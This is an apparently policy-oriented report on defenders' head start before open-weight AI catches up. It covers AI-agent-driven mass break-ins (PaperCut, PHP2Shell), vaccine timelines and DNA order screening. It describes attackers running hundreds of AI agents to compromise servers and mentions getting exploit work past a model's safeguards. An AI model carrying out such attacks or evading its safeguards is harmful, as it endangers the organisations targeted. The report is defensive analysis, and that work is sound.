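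The lead time for 90% coverage is therefore between about four and 16 months. Reaching 95% would take longer than any of the windows unless owners replace or isolate the machines they never patch. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes a steady pace. They could also be too optimistic if there is a surge of AI-discovered flaws.

These estimates also apply only to flaws that have a patch when the window opens. When the fix comes later, as with browsers, the lag gives no extra time. After one week, 69% of cases are still unpatched by the same estimates in the Qualys data, and 94% at the pace Moody's measured. Rapid7 found that most exploitation had begun by then.

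## The attacks of autumn 2026

Reports of AI-assisted break-ins rose sharply in the weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August 2026. Authorities in Britain, Japan and the United States all described an increase, and some people began calling October "Black October".

The evidence that open-weight models caught up before defenders were ready is mixed. The timing suggests they did, but in the best-documented campaign the attacker used a different open model, probably a less capable one. Researchers working with closed models had found the flaws that caused the most alarm, and the maintainers of the affected software had spent months in 2024 and 2025 unable to agree on a fix.

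### PaperCut: hundreds of break-ins within a week

PaperCut makes software that schools, libraries and companies use to track and charge for printing. On 27 August it published an advisory about flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. Four days later an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started work on them. GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers by letting them scan and attack machines it controls, had been following one of the attacker's servers since early July. Its timeline of the campaign is unusually precise:

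| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker downloads the advisory and the program's versions from before and after the fix |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | The attacker has administrator control of that organisation's whole network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts, with 11 organisations compromised in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
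| 1 September, 23:12 | The total passes 223 systems |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems. GreyNoise identified 395 of the organisations that owned them, across 48 countries. Hundreds of AI agents carried out most of the attack. They ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, which the attacker had connected to a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

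Owners had less than five days between the advisory and the first break-in. At the patching speeds measured for other flaws, most systems would still have lacked the fix by then. As with browser fixes, a longer open-weight lag would not have helped, because the attacker already had a good enough model when owners learned of the flaws.

Whichever DeepSeek model the attacker used was probably weaker than GLM-5.3, which CAISI judged in mid-September to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. PaperCut was also much easier to attack than a browser. The preparation window for flaws like PaperCut's had therefore closed before GLM-5.3 came out.

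Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who was already relying on a DeepSeek model before the autumn to write code, assess flaws and choose targets. Experienced attackers therefore probably adopt open models with almost no delay. Both cases are weaker evidence about novices. The PaperCut attacker had been targeting several other makers' network equipment since July and was evidently experienced.

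The break-ins did less damage than their number suggests. The attacker collected passwords from 280 of the 440 systems but gained administrator control of the network at only 12 organisations, about 3%. At one target, a Cloudflare filter that blocks suspicious web traffic stopped the attack. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still works against AI agents.

The 3% figure only weakly supports that conclusion, because the attacker never followed up on many of the victims. The networks the attacker did take over each took between 5 and 144 minutes, with one American high school taking seven. The attacker might have taken over some of the others just as quickly had they tried. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access, and stolen passwords can remain useful for a long time.

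### PHP2Shell: a two-year-old problem and a 71-day repair

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use them to run commands on a web server without logging in.

The maintainers had known about part of the problem for around two years. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs in 2024 while fixing a different problem found by an outside audit. Nobody knew of a way to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback. One might break existing websites, another might give attackers a new way to crash servers, and another needed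 changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which funds PHP's development, calls this a "structural failure" and blames the decision process and a lack of staff.

AI restarted the work by showing that the problem was dangerous. *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme for open-source maintainers that OpenAI had launched in June 2026. The programme combines OpenAI's strongest models for security work with engineers who review the findings and help with repairs. Calif, a security firm in the programme, began auditing PHP on 30 July and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August.

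*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found PHP2Shell before attackers did. A person had found the first signs two years earlier, so it is fairer to say that AI-assisted researchers were the first to show what an attacker could do with it. This matters for anyone planning to use a head start, because the maintainers already had the warning they needed to begin a repair but lacked a reason to prioritize it.

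From 11 August the repair was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security, and it took 71 days. That is well inside the four months of the short window. But it began 126 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after that announcement. Treating the 126 days as a negative early start, and assuming that attackers adopt the open model at once, gives

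$$\text{exposure} = 71 - (-126 + 143 + 0) = 54 \text{ days}$$

If the same team had begun on 7 April and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in mid-June, more than two months before the weights came out. This comparison is a little unfair to the maintainers, who had no proof of the danger in April. They had PHP scanned with Mythos earlier in the year, but the PHP Foundation credits the later reports with making the full impact clear. It is also unknown whether GLM-5.3 could have found the flaws or built the attack without help, so the 54 days are only a possible exposure.

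The maintainers were also busy. Since 1 July they had published 15 other or related vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helped sort the reports, but a person made every decision and worked on every patch.

### The leak and the first attacks

The people who knew about the flaws had agreed to keep them secret until the fix was ready, an arrangement known as an embargo. It held until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. The PHP team then told users to prepare for a release the next day and reserved the right to publish sooner if details leaked or attacks began (notice quoted in Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*).

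*PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that Amazon traced the earliest attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix. The leak of 20 October therefore cannot explain them. Nobody has established whether someone found the flaws independently or news of them leaked earlier than the Foundation realised. Several organisations knew about the flaws by August and September, and each additional one made a leak more likely.

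Once the fix was public, attackers tried to exploit the flaws, with little success at first. Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful break-in (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. Banks in Japan went offline, which protects a site within hours but leaves its customers without the service.

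GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives the clearest picture of the following week. Between 21 and 28 October, GreyNoise's machines recorded about 209,000 attempts from 414 internet addresses, some used only for scouting. Two attempts succeeded, both from one address on 28 October, nearly seven days after the fix came out. Many attempts must have been crude or aimed at machines that were not vulnerable, so two successes in 209,000 does not measure the risk to an unpatched server. The delay is more informative, since mass scanning began at once but a working attack took longer to appear on these machines than GLM-5.3 had needed against Firefox.

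Other victims had less time. On 26 October, CISA listed both flaws as known to be exploited. Two days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. So capable attackers were succeeding while most of the internet was seeing failed attempts. On 30 October, the security journalist Zack Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, still judged that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted".

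On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical flaws, including one that the PHP2Shell fix had left open. Owners who had updated promptly in October had to update again, much as Log4j's users did in December 2021.

### How quickly servers got the fix

It is less clear how quickly owners installed the October release, but patching speeds measured for other known-exploited flaws allow a rough estimate. If owners patched as quickly as Qualys's customers, about 25% of affected servers would still lack the fix on 5 December. At the speed Moody's measured, about 70% would. Both figures are projections from other software, and owners may have patched PHP faster or slower.

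Hosting companies may speed up patching, because one company can update thousands of sites without waiting for their owners. Laravel, which makes a popular PHP toolkit and hosts websites, said on 20 October that it was working with the PHP Foundation to add the fix to its services as quickly as possible.

Some sites will probably stay vulnerable for a long time because they run old versions of PHP. The flaws affect every version since 5.4, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), but the PHP project released fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5. Owners of sites on older versions have to get a fix from another supplier or upgrade PHP, and upgrading can break the site's code. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, noted that many servers were running outdated versions. Some of these sites have probably had no maintenance for years.

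### The official warnings

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. In the NCSC's view, AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were not new in kind.

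*Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is nearly eight times as many per day. On 5 December the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

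PHP2Shell and PaperCut, the two best-known cases, explain almost none of the increase in breaches in Japan. The regulator's count ended on 16 October, one day before Amazon saw the earliest PHP2Shell attempt, and only 2 of the 440 compromised PaperCut systems were in Japan. Most of the increase therefore came from a broader range of attacks, and many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI.

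Some of the rise may still come from reporting. Companies look harder for intrusions when they are in the news, and a single breach at a shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports. Companies also report breaches some time after they happen, so the October figure probably includes attacks from September. These effects alone seem unlikely to produce an eightfold increase, but they could account for a good part of it. The British and American warnings are harder to assess because they did not include comparable counts.

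### What open weights can explain

An increase that follows the release of a strong open-weight model is what we would expect if the model caused it. We would expect the same increase if attackers had got better at using closed models, or if agent tools such as Codex had improved. The individual cases give a more detailed but very incomplete picture:

| Event | AI known to be involved | Part played by open weights |
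|---|---|---|
| Attack on WordPress built by a researcher, July | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a closed model | None |
| Discovery that PHP2Shell was exploitable, August | Research under OpenAI's programme, using closed models | None known |
| PaperCut break-ins, August and September | A DeepSeek model | Probably large |
| PHP2Shell attacks, October | Not established | Unknown |
| Rise in attacks seen by the NCSC | Cheap open models and resold access | Some, but the share is unknown |
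| Rise in Japanese breach reports | AI of unknown kinds in many cases | Unknown |

The WordPress case shows that an attacker may have little need for open weights. In July the security firm Searchlight Cyber disclosed a flaw that let an anonymous visitor take over a standard WordPress site. One of its researchers, Adam Kues, described how he had built the attack with a model that OpenAI sells to subscribers (Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*). Kues was working for defenders, but a criminal who could get similar work past the same model's safeguards would not have had to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

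Even PaperCut is an imperfect example, because GreyNoise does not say in its summary which model the attacker used or who hosted it. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models but also sells access to them. If DeepSeek was the host, it could in principle have cut the attacker off, as OpenAI could with its own models. The published weights would then have mattered less for this campaign than for a later one, since an attacker who loses one account can move to another host or run the model privately.

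The NCSC's mention of resold access suggests that, without open models, some attackers would have bought that access instead, at a higher price and with a greater risk of losing it. The number of attacks that used an open model is therefore an upper limit on the number that happened only because the model was open. The PaperCut campaign probably depended at least partly on the model being open, because a closed developer would have had a fair chance of noticing hundreds of agents attacking hundreds of organisations at once.

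### Would an open-weight Mythos in April have been a disaster?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that releasing a model like Mythos with open weights in April would have been an acceleration and not a disaster. He qualified that view on 30 October, after the worst of the PHP2Shell alarm. Others took the events of October as proof that defenders' head start had been too short.

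Several facts support Lambert's original position. An open model made attacks faster and cheaper, but the NCSC saw no new kinds of attack. A flaw in PHP, the language behind most of the web, led to far fewer break-ins than people feared. The Mythos scan of PHP apparently did not reveal how dangerous the flaws were, so an attacker with the same model in April might have missed the danger too.

But all of this happened after defenders had used the best closed models for nearly five months. If Mythos had been open-weight in April, attackers could have used it to search Firefox and wolfSSL for flaws that defenders had fixed by October. The limited harm in October is therefore poor evidence that an open-weight release in April would have done little harm. Lambert's argument is stronger for attacks on flaws that already have a fix, which attackers were already carrying out with weaker models.

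The opposite argument has a similar weakness. PHP's head start did end too soon, by 54 days on the calculation above, but the maintainers lost far more time than that to indecision. An extra two months would have helped only if they had still begun in August. With PaperCut, the length of the head start made almost no difference to the patch itself.

Counting the attacks made with each model, before and after each major open release, would settle the dispute. Hosting companies and closed developers hold parts of that information, and incident responders sometimes recover an attacker's tools, as happened here. Until somebody combines such records, the events of October support a narrower conclusion, that the head start was long enough for a determined repair and that several important repairs started late.

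### What ordinary good practice would have stopped

The NCSC also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. If that is right, defenders could have used the window mainly for work they already knew how to do, without waiting for AI to find each new flaw.

The PaperCut attacks support this fairly well. GreyNoise found that, in the 12 organisations that lost control of their networks, the attacker had used one of three weaknesses: administrators' passwords left on the print server, a pair of Windows flaws from 2021 that the owner had never patched, or a print server that had administrator rights over the whole network. An organisation could have fixed all three before August without knowing that PaperCut had a flaw. It could also have taken the print server off the public internet, which would have stopped this attacker from reaching it. A single organisation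 can usually make such changes in days or weeks, well within a four-month window.

The difficulty is getting everyone to make these changes. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 compromised systems (46%). GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's customer base, not to deliberate targeting, but many of the victims were schools, which often have few security staff. They could have followed the same advice at any time in the five years since 2021. PaperCut's defaults added to the risk, because the program runs with the highest level of access on a Windows machine unless the customer changes the setting. Safer defaults would protect customers who never read the advice, although existing customers would still have to install the new version.

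Good practice protects less against a flaw like PHP2Shell, because a public website has to accept visits from strangers and no owner could have installed the fix on 17 October. Owners could still limit what a hijacked web server can reach. According to Arghire, an attacker who exploits one of the flaws that PHP fixed in November gets only the access that the PHP process has. That may be a single website if the server is well separated, but otherwise it may include the customer database and the passwords to everything else.

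## COVID-19 vaccines and the 100-day target

A vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software patch, and developers usually cannot start until they know which pathogen to target. The fastest vaccine development on record, for COVID-19, took 326 days, or almost eleven months, from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation by a major regulator. Most recent estimates of the open-weight lag are shorter, at four to seven months. Many poorer countries then waited another year after that first authorisation for enough doses.

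A longer lag would not shorten that wait, because nobody can work out from a model's abilities which pathogen an attacker will use. It could still give governments time for preparations that help against many diseases, such as trial networks, factories and stockpiles. Some of these take only a few months, but the research behind the COVID-19 vaccines took years.

### From genome to first authorisation

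Chinese authorities shared the genome on 11 January 2020. Within two days, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of Moderna's vaccine, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) gives the later dates for ten vaccines. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is an international body that funds vaccine development. The three fastest vaccines took this long:

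| Stage | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna | Oxford-AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome to first human dose | 103 days | 65 days | 103 days |
| First human dose to start of large trial | 95 days | 133 days | 35 days |
| Start of large trial to first authorisation by a major regulator | 128 days | 144 days | 216 days |
| Total | 326 days | 342 days | 354 days |

Moderna gave its first dose on 16 March, 38 days before the other two. Pfizer-BioNTech caught up by merging trial phases that Moderna ran separately. Both large trials began on 27 July, so Moderna's early start made no difference to who finished first.

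The previous record for a new vaccine was nearly five years, according to CEPI's *The Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit*. Developers and regulators made up most of the difference after the design stage:

| Step | Usual time | Fastest COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| First experimental batches | several months | 1 week (BioNTech) |
| Large trials | 26 to 48 months | about 4 months |
| Preparing trial data for analysis | 3 to 6 weeks | 22 hours (Pfizer) |
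| Regulators' review | 12 months | under 1 month |
| Waiting between steps | about 12 months | under 3 weeks |

A company normally waits for good results before it pays for the next trial or for a factory. In 2020 governments took on much of the financial risk, so companies could do these steps at the same time. AstraZeneca began commercial-scale production in early summer, while its mid-stage trials were still running. Regulators also read results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

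The large trials were quick partly because many people were catching the disease. These trials compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers, so they cannot finish until enough volunteers fall ill. AstraZeneca ran trials in South Africa and Brazil because cases were low in the northern hemisphere at the time. In a small outbreak, the same trial could take much longer.

### The research that came first

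The 326 days do not include years of earlier work on related viruses. Scientists had studied the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS and knew that a vaccine should target the spike protein on the virus's surface. They had also learned to hold the protein in the shape it has before the virus fuses with a human cell, which produces a stronger immune response.

The developers also had vaccine platforms, which are reusable technologies that can carry genetic instructions for different targets. Moderna's platform uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that makes the body's cells produce the target protein. The US government had awarded Moderna up to $125 million in 2016 to develop mRNA vaccines against Zika, and the company reused safety data from its Zika and MERS vaccines. Oxford's platform, ChAdOx1, uses a harmless virus as the carrier. CEPI had committed up to $19 million to develop ChAdOx1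 vaccines against MERS and two other diseases. BioNTech could make its first batches in a week because it had a production line for experimental cancer treatments.

Without this work, COVID-19 vaccines would have taken much longer. CEPI warns that developers may not find a good vaccine target in every future pathogen, and gives HIV as an example of a virus that still has no effective vaccine.

### Getting doses to people

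The first person outside a trial received a dose on 8 December 2020, six days after Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) reports that Britain, Israel and Singapore reached high coverage during 2021. But by the end of that year, almost two years after the virus's genome was published, more than 40 countries had vaccinated less than 20% of their people, and more than 90 had missed the World Health Organization's (WHO) target of 40%.

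*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) attributes the missed targets to vaccine shortages. COVAX, the international programme that bought doses for poorer countries, had too little money to secure early supplies, and then faced export bans and production problems. Even so, the paper estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use.

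The lead time was less than 11 months for the first Britons vaccinated, but over 90 countries took more than 23 months to vaccinate 40% of their populations.

### What the hundred days cover

After COVID-19, CEPI proposed that a vaccine should be ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of the recognition of a pandemic pathogen. The G7 and G20 groups of countries endorsed the goal, and the 100 Days Mission now also covers tests and treatments. For vaccines, CEPI divides the time roughly like this:

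- 30 days to adapt an existing prototype vaccine to the new pathogen and make the first batches
- 60 days to test it in a rapidly growing group of volunteers
- 10 days for regulators to complete their review

CEPI estimated that developers could reach about 250 to 300 days just by combining the best methods of 2020. Reaching 100 days would require regulators to authorise a vaccine on the basis of a promising immune response, before anyone knows how well it prevents disease. At first, only the people at highest risk would receive it, while the large trials continued.

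China authorised Sinopharm's COVID-19 vaccine 193 days after the virus's genome was published, and Russia authorised Sputnik V after 213 days, both without results from a large trial. CEPI found no evident harm from these early approvals, but none of the strictest regulators took the same risk. Early approval also depends on knowing which immune response predicts protection, which scientists may not know for a new virus.

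The hundred days do not include the time before anyone recognises the outbreak, or the time needed to make and deliver enough doses. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, has called for a "second 100 days" for production and delivery. CEPI also lists five things that must exist before the outbreak:

- prototype vaccines for each of the most dangerous virus families
- trial sites around the world that are ready to start
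- early signs in the blood that reliably predict protection
- factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine
- surveillance that detects and identifies new pathogens early

A vaccine in 100 days could save many lives. CEPI's *What will it take?* reports just over 2 million COVID-19 cases worldwide by April 2020, when a 100-day vaccine would have arrived, and almost 70 million by December. Barnsley and colleagues estimate that starting vaccination on 20 April 2020 would have prevented 8.33 million more deaths by the end of 2021, or 11.01 million with enough production and stronger health systems.

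The lower estimate is more optimistic than it looks because it assumes that each country would have vaccinated people at the pace it actually achieved, but 232 days earlier. Manufacturers spent much of those 232 days expanding production. The 8.33 million is therefore the benefit of a 100-day vaccine if the capacity to produce it had already existed.

### The first full test, in 2026

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016. WHO declared an international emergency two days later. Scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007, but no vaccine had been approved. Several candidates existed in early forms, but none was of high enough quality to give to people, according to *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* from the International Pandemic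 Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress on the mission.

Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic. The Serum Institute of India made the vaccine for the first trials in two weeks once it had the materials, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026).

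On 25 August, 100 days after WHO declared the emergency, two vaccines were in small safety trials and none had authorisation. The first vaccine designed for the virus, Oxford's ChAdOx1 BDBV, entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, day 197. Pfizer and Moderna had begun their large COVID-19 trials 198 days after the SARS-CoV-2 genome was published. The two counts start from slightly different events, but on this measure five years of work on the 100 Days Mission had not made the process faster.

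Research and trial preparation contributed more to the delay than production did. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses by 30 November. Scientists had little earlier data on vaccines against this virus and still could not measure immune responses quickly. They had useful blood samples from survivors of earlier outbreaks, but cross-border agreements and transport problems delayed their use. The DRC also had to prepare the trial during an armed conflict.

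DR Congo had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases, including 6,082 deaths, by 29 November, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). This makes the outbreak the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record.

### Falling budgets

In January, before the outbreak, IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concluded that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding for tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in the 2024 financial year, and treatments lost the most. Most candidate products were stuck at the first stage of human trials, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026).

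Larger cuts followed in 2025, when the United States, Britain, Germany and France reduced funding for international health and research. The US government closed Project NextGen, which funded better COVID-19 vaccines, and a network of centres that developed antiviral drugs. In August 2025, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ended nearly $500 million of federal funding for mRNA vaccine research. Madad says in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* that this decision puts millions of lives at risk.

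The loss is serious, because the two fastest COVID-19 vaccines both used mRNA. But other platforms can also be fast. Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine reached volunteers about a week before Moderna's and entered the efficacy trial first. The United States also still funds some of this work. IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 30* reports that BARDA, the US biomedical research agency, is supporting two non-mRNA Bundibugyo vaccines. The State Department also contributes to CEPI's Bundibugyo programme.

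Other signs from Washington are less encouraging. Staff at the US infectious-disease institute were ordered to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. CIDRAP's *Quick takes* describes a dispute over $600 million that Congress had approved for Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines.

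New money has covered only part of the gap. In September 2026, Norway, Britain and Ethiopia pledged $240 million to CEPI's five-year plan for 2027 to 2031 (CEPI, 2026). That is about half of what the United States withdrew from mRNA research alone.

### When the clock starts

A software company can search its own code for flaws as soon as a better model exists. Vaccine developers cannot prepare in the same way, because a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus might help with many different viruses. Development of a particular vaccine usually starts when doctors find the first patients and scientists identify the cause.

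Suppose a closed model shows such an ability, an open-weight model matches it four months later, and an attacker needs six more months to cause an outbreak. The outbreak starts in month 10, and at the pace of COVID-19 the first vaccine authorisation comes in month 21. If the lag were 18 months instead, the outbreak would start in month 24 and the authorisation would come in month 35, so people would still wait about 11 months for an authorised vaccine.

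The extra 14 months would help only if defenders used them to shorten vaccine development. If better preparation cut development from 326 days to 250, for example, people would get the first doses two and a half months sooner. CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* similarly says that, for natural outbreaks, the mission begins "long before" anyone declares an emergency.

Defenders can also make vaccines in advance against known pathogens that an attacker might choose. But there are many such pathogens, and the Bundibugyo outbreak shows that a virus can be known for almost two decades and still have no vaccine. An attacker who knows which vaccines exist could pick a pathogen without one.

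Some preparations avoid this problem because they work against many pathogens. A good respirator filters airborne particles whatever virus they carry. Researchers are also studying vaccines that would protect against a group of viruses. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* models such a vaccine for the group that includes the SARS and COVID-19 viruses. Countries would stockpile it and use it while developers made a vaccine for the specific virus.

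### How long general preparation takes

Preparations that use existing products or factories can be quick, while building new capacity has usually taken years:

| Preparation | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Make trial doses in a prepared factory | Serum Institute, Bundibugyo vaccine, 2026 | 2 weeks once materials arrived |
| Ship doses from an existing stockpile | Ervebo vaccine to the DRC, 2026 | under 4 weeks after WHO's advisers backed a trial |
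| Start commercial production in existing factories | AstraZeneca, 2020 | about 2 to 3 months after the first agreements |
| Create a global stockpile of an existing vaccine | Mpox, 2024 to 2026 | about 2 years after the emergency began |
| Develop a platform far enough to reuse it | Moderna, 2016 to 2020 | 3 to 4 years after the Zika award |
| Report outbreaks sooner | Ebola, 2014 to 2026 | up to 12 years |

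The Ervebo case shows that a vaccine stockpile is useful only if the vaccine works against the virus causing the outbreak. Doses of Ervebo were available when the Bundibugyo outbreak began, but the vaccine protects against the more common Zaire type of Ebola. WHO's advisers did not recommend a trial until 31 July, 75 days into the emergency, when new data suggested that Ervebo might also work against Bundibugyo virus. According to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026), the stockpile's managers then released 70,000 doses, and the first shipment had arrived by 25 August. Nobody yet knows how well the vaccine protects against Bundibugyo.

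Setting up a new stockpile takes longer, even when the vaccine already exists. Africa's public health agency declared mpox an emergency in August 2024, and a global mpox vaccine stockpile launched about two years later, according to Gavi's *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world respond*. Governments could probably stockpile masks and other protective equipment faster if they bought them before a crisis, when manufacturers have spare capacity.

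Progress on new factories is harder to judge from the available record, but it has been slow in Africa. Africa imported 99% of its vaccines until 2021, and several companies and governments then announced plans for local production. Five years later, organisations responding to the Bundibugyo outbreak had only started to discuss making vaccines for it in Africa.

CEPI estimates that the delay between the first case and a report to WHO was three months for the West African epidemic, one month for COVID-19 and less than two weeks for the Bundibugyo outbreak. Better surveillance is a likely reason for the shorter delays, but three outbreaks are not enough to establish a trend, and the DRC had experience from 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks. Vaccination campaigns also depend on surveillance after the first report. Lurie and Kelland write that case reporting and contact tracing in the DRC were still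 too weak in August to support an effective campaign.

Existing trial networks can start work within days. CEPI activated six networks of laboratories, trial specialists and manufacturers within three days of the emergency declaration. A trial of two Ebola treatments enrolled its 200th patient within 14 weeks of the outbreak's start, faster than any earlier randomised trial of its kind. These networks depend on more than a decade of investment in research on Ebola and related viruses.

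### How much AI could speed this up

AI is already helping at the start of the process. IPPS reported in January 2026 that language models were improving the design of antigens, the parts of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise. They were also helping researchers find new uses for existing drugs and monitor diseases. Its examples include CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine and VaxSeer, an MIT tool that helps choose strains for flu vaccines. IPPS also warns that AI tools for biological design could help people create new or modified pathogens.

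Faster design saves little time when the target is familiar. Moderna's design took two days in 2020, out of a total of 342. Even if AI had eliminated all the time before the first human dose, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine would still have needed 223 days, or just over seven months, for trials and review.

Designing better vaccines could save more time than designing vaccines faster. A vaccine that works after one dose needs no interval between doses, so its trial can finish sooner, and health workers have to reach each person only once. A broadly protective vaccine could be ready before an outbreak starts. AI may also be especially valuable for unfamiliar viruses, where finding a good vaccine target might otherwise take months or years.

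Predicting protection early would save the most time. The immune system normally takes two to three weeks to respond fully, and a large trial then has to wait for participants to become infected. If AI could identify signs in the blood that reliably predict protection, regulators might authorise a vaccine months earlier. In 2022 CEPI thought that gaps in understanding of the immune system limited this work more than computing did. AI has improved a lot since then, but researchers still have to check its predictions against data from vaccinated people.

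AI can also speed up the paperwork around a trial. Pfizer prepared its data in 22 hours in 2020, partly by using AI, and regulators could use current models to review applications. AI will probably do less to speed up manufacture and delivery, because factories still need equipment, raw materials and safety checks on each batch, and health workers have to keep vaccines cold and win people's trust.

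### What fits in four, seven and eighteen months

The records from 2020 and 2026 suggest what defenders could finish in each window:

| Window | If they know the pathogen | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | First human doses of a vaccine on an existing platform | Agreements on sharing samples, standard trial plans, orders for protective equipment |
| 7 months | Early safety and immune results; start of an efficacy trial if there is an outbreak | First human trials of a few prototype vaccines |
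| 18 months | Authorised vaccines and high coverage in some rich countries | Larger stocks of existing products, more trial sites, existing factories adapted to new vaccines |

The second column assumes emergency funding and a familiar type of virus. By early November, less than six months into the emergency, WHO's advisers had enough early results to recommend two Bundibugyo vaccines for the efficacy trial, which is why that step fits in seven months. Eight of the ten COVID-19 vaccines on CEPI's list had approval from a major regulator or WHO within 18 months. The list includes only vaccines that succeeded, so a developer starting today should expect worse odds.

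The third column is more relevant to the open-weight lag, but it relies more on judgement. Without an outbreak, developers cannot run an efficacy trial, because nobody is catching the disease. At most, they could have a prototype ready with good safety and immune data. Governments also rarely spend at an emergency pace before people are dying, so even an 18-month window might produce less than the table suggests.

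Attackers also need materials and laboratory skill, and acquiring them could add months to any of these windows. But building a new vaccine platform, or a vaccine industry in a region without one, would probably take too long even then. Vaccine capacity also has to be maintained, since an attack could come years after the model's release, and the cuts of 2025 show how quickly governments can stop paying for it.

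## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA online from companies that ship it within days. Screening means checking each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for them. Suppliers can screen orders before any attack, and the same check covers every pathogen on their list, whereas vaccine developers usually have to wait until they know the pathogen.

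Microsoft researchers and their partners recently took ten months to fix a serious weakness in screening software. The US government took 18 months to replace one screening rule with another, and the new rule will not take full effect until October 2027, 29 months after an executive order called for it.

### How suppliers check an order

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that an order gives the supplier useful information about what the customer wants and who the customer is. Software compares the requested sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. The supplier also checks the customer's identity, institution and research purpose, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*.

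Official databases of regulated pathogens and toxins are not organised by sequence, so the industry had to work out which sequences screening software should look for. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an association of DNA suppliers, maintains a shared database. In 2025 it set up a separate body to agree on a list of sequences that every screening tool should catch, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

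### Ten months to fix the software

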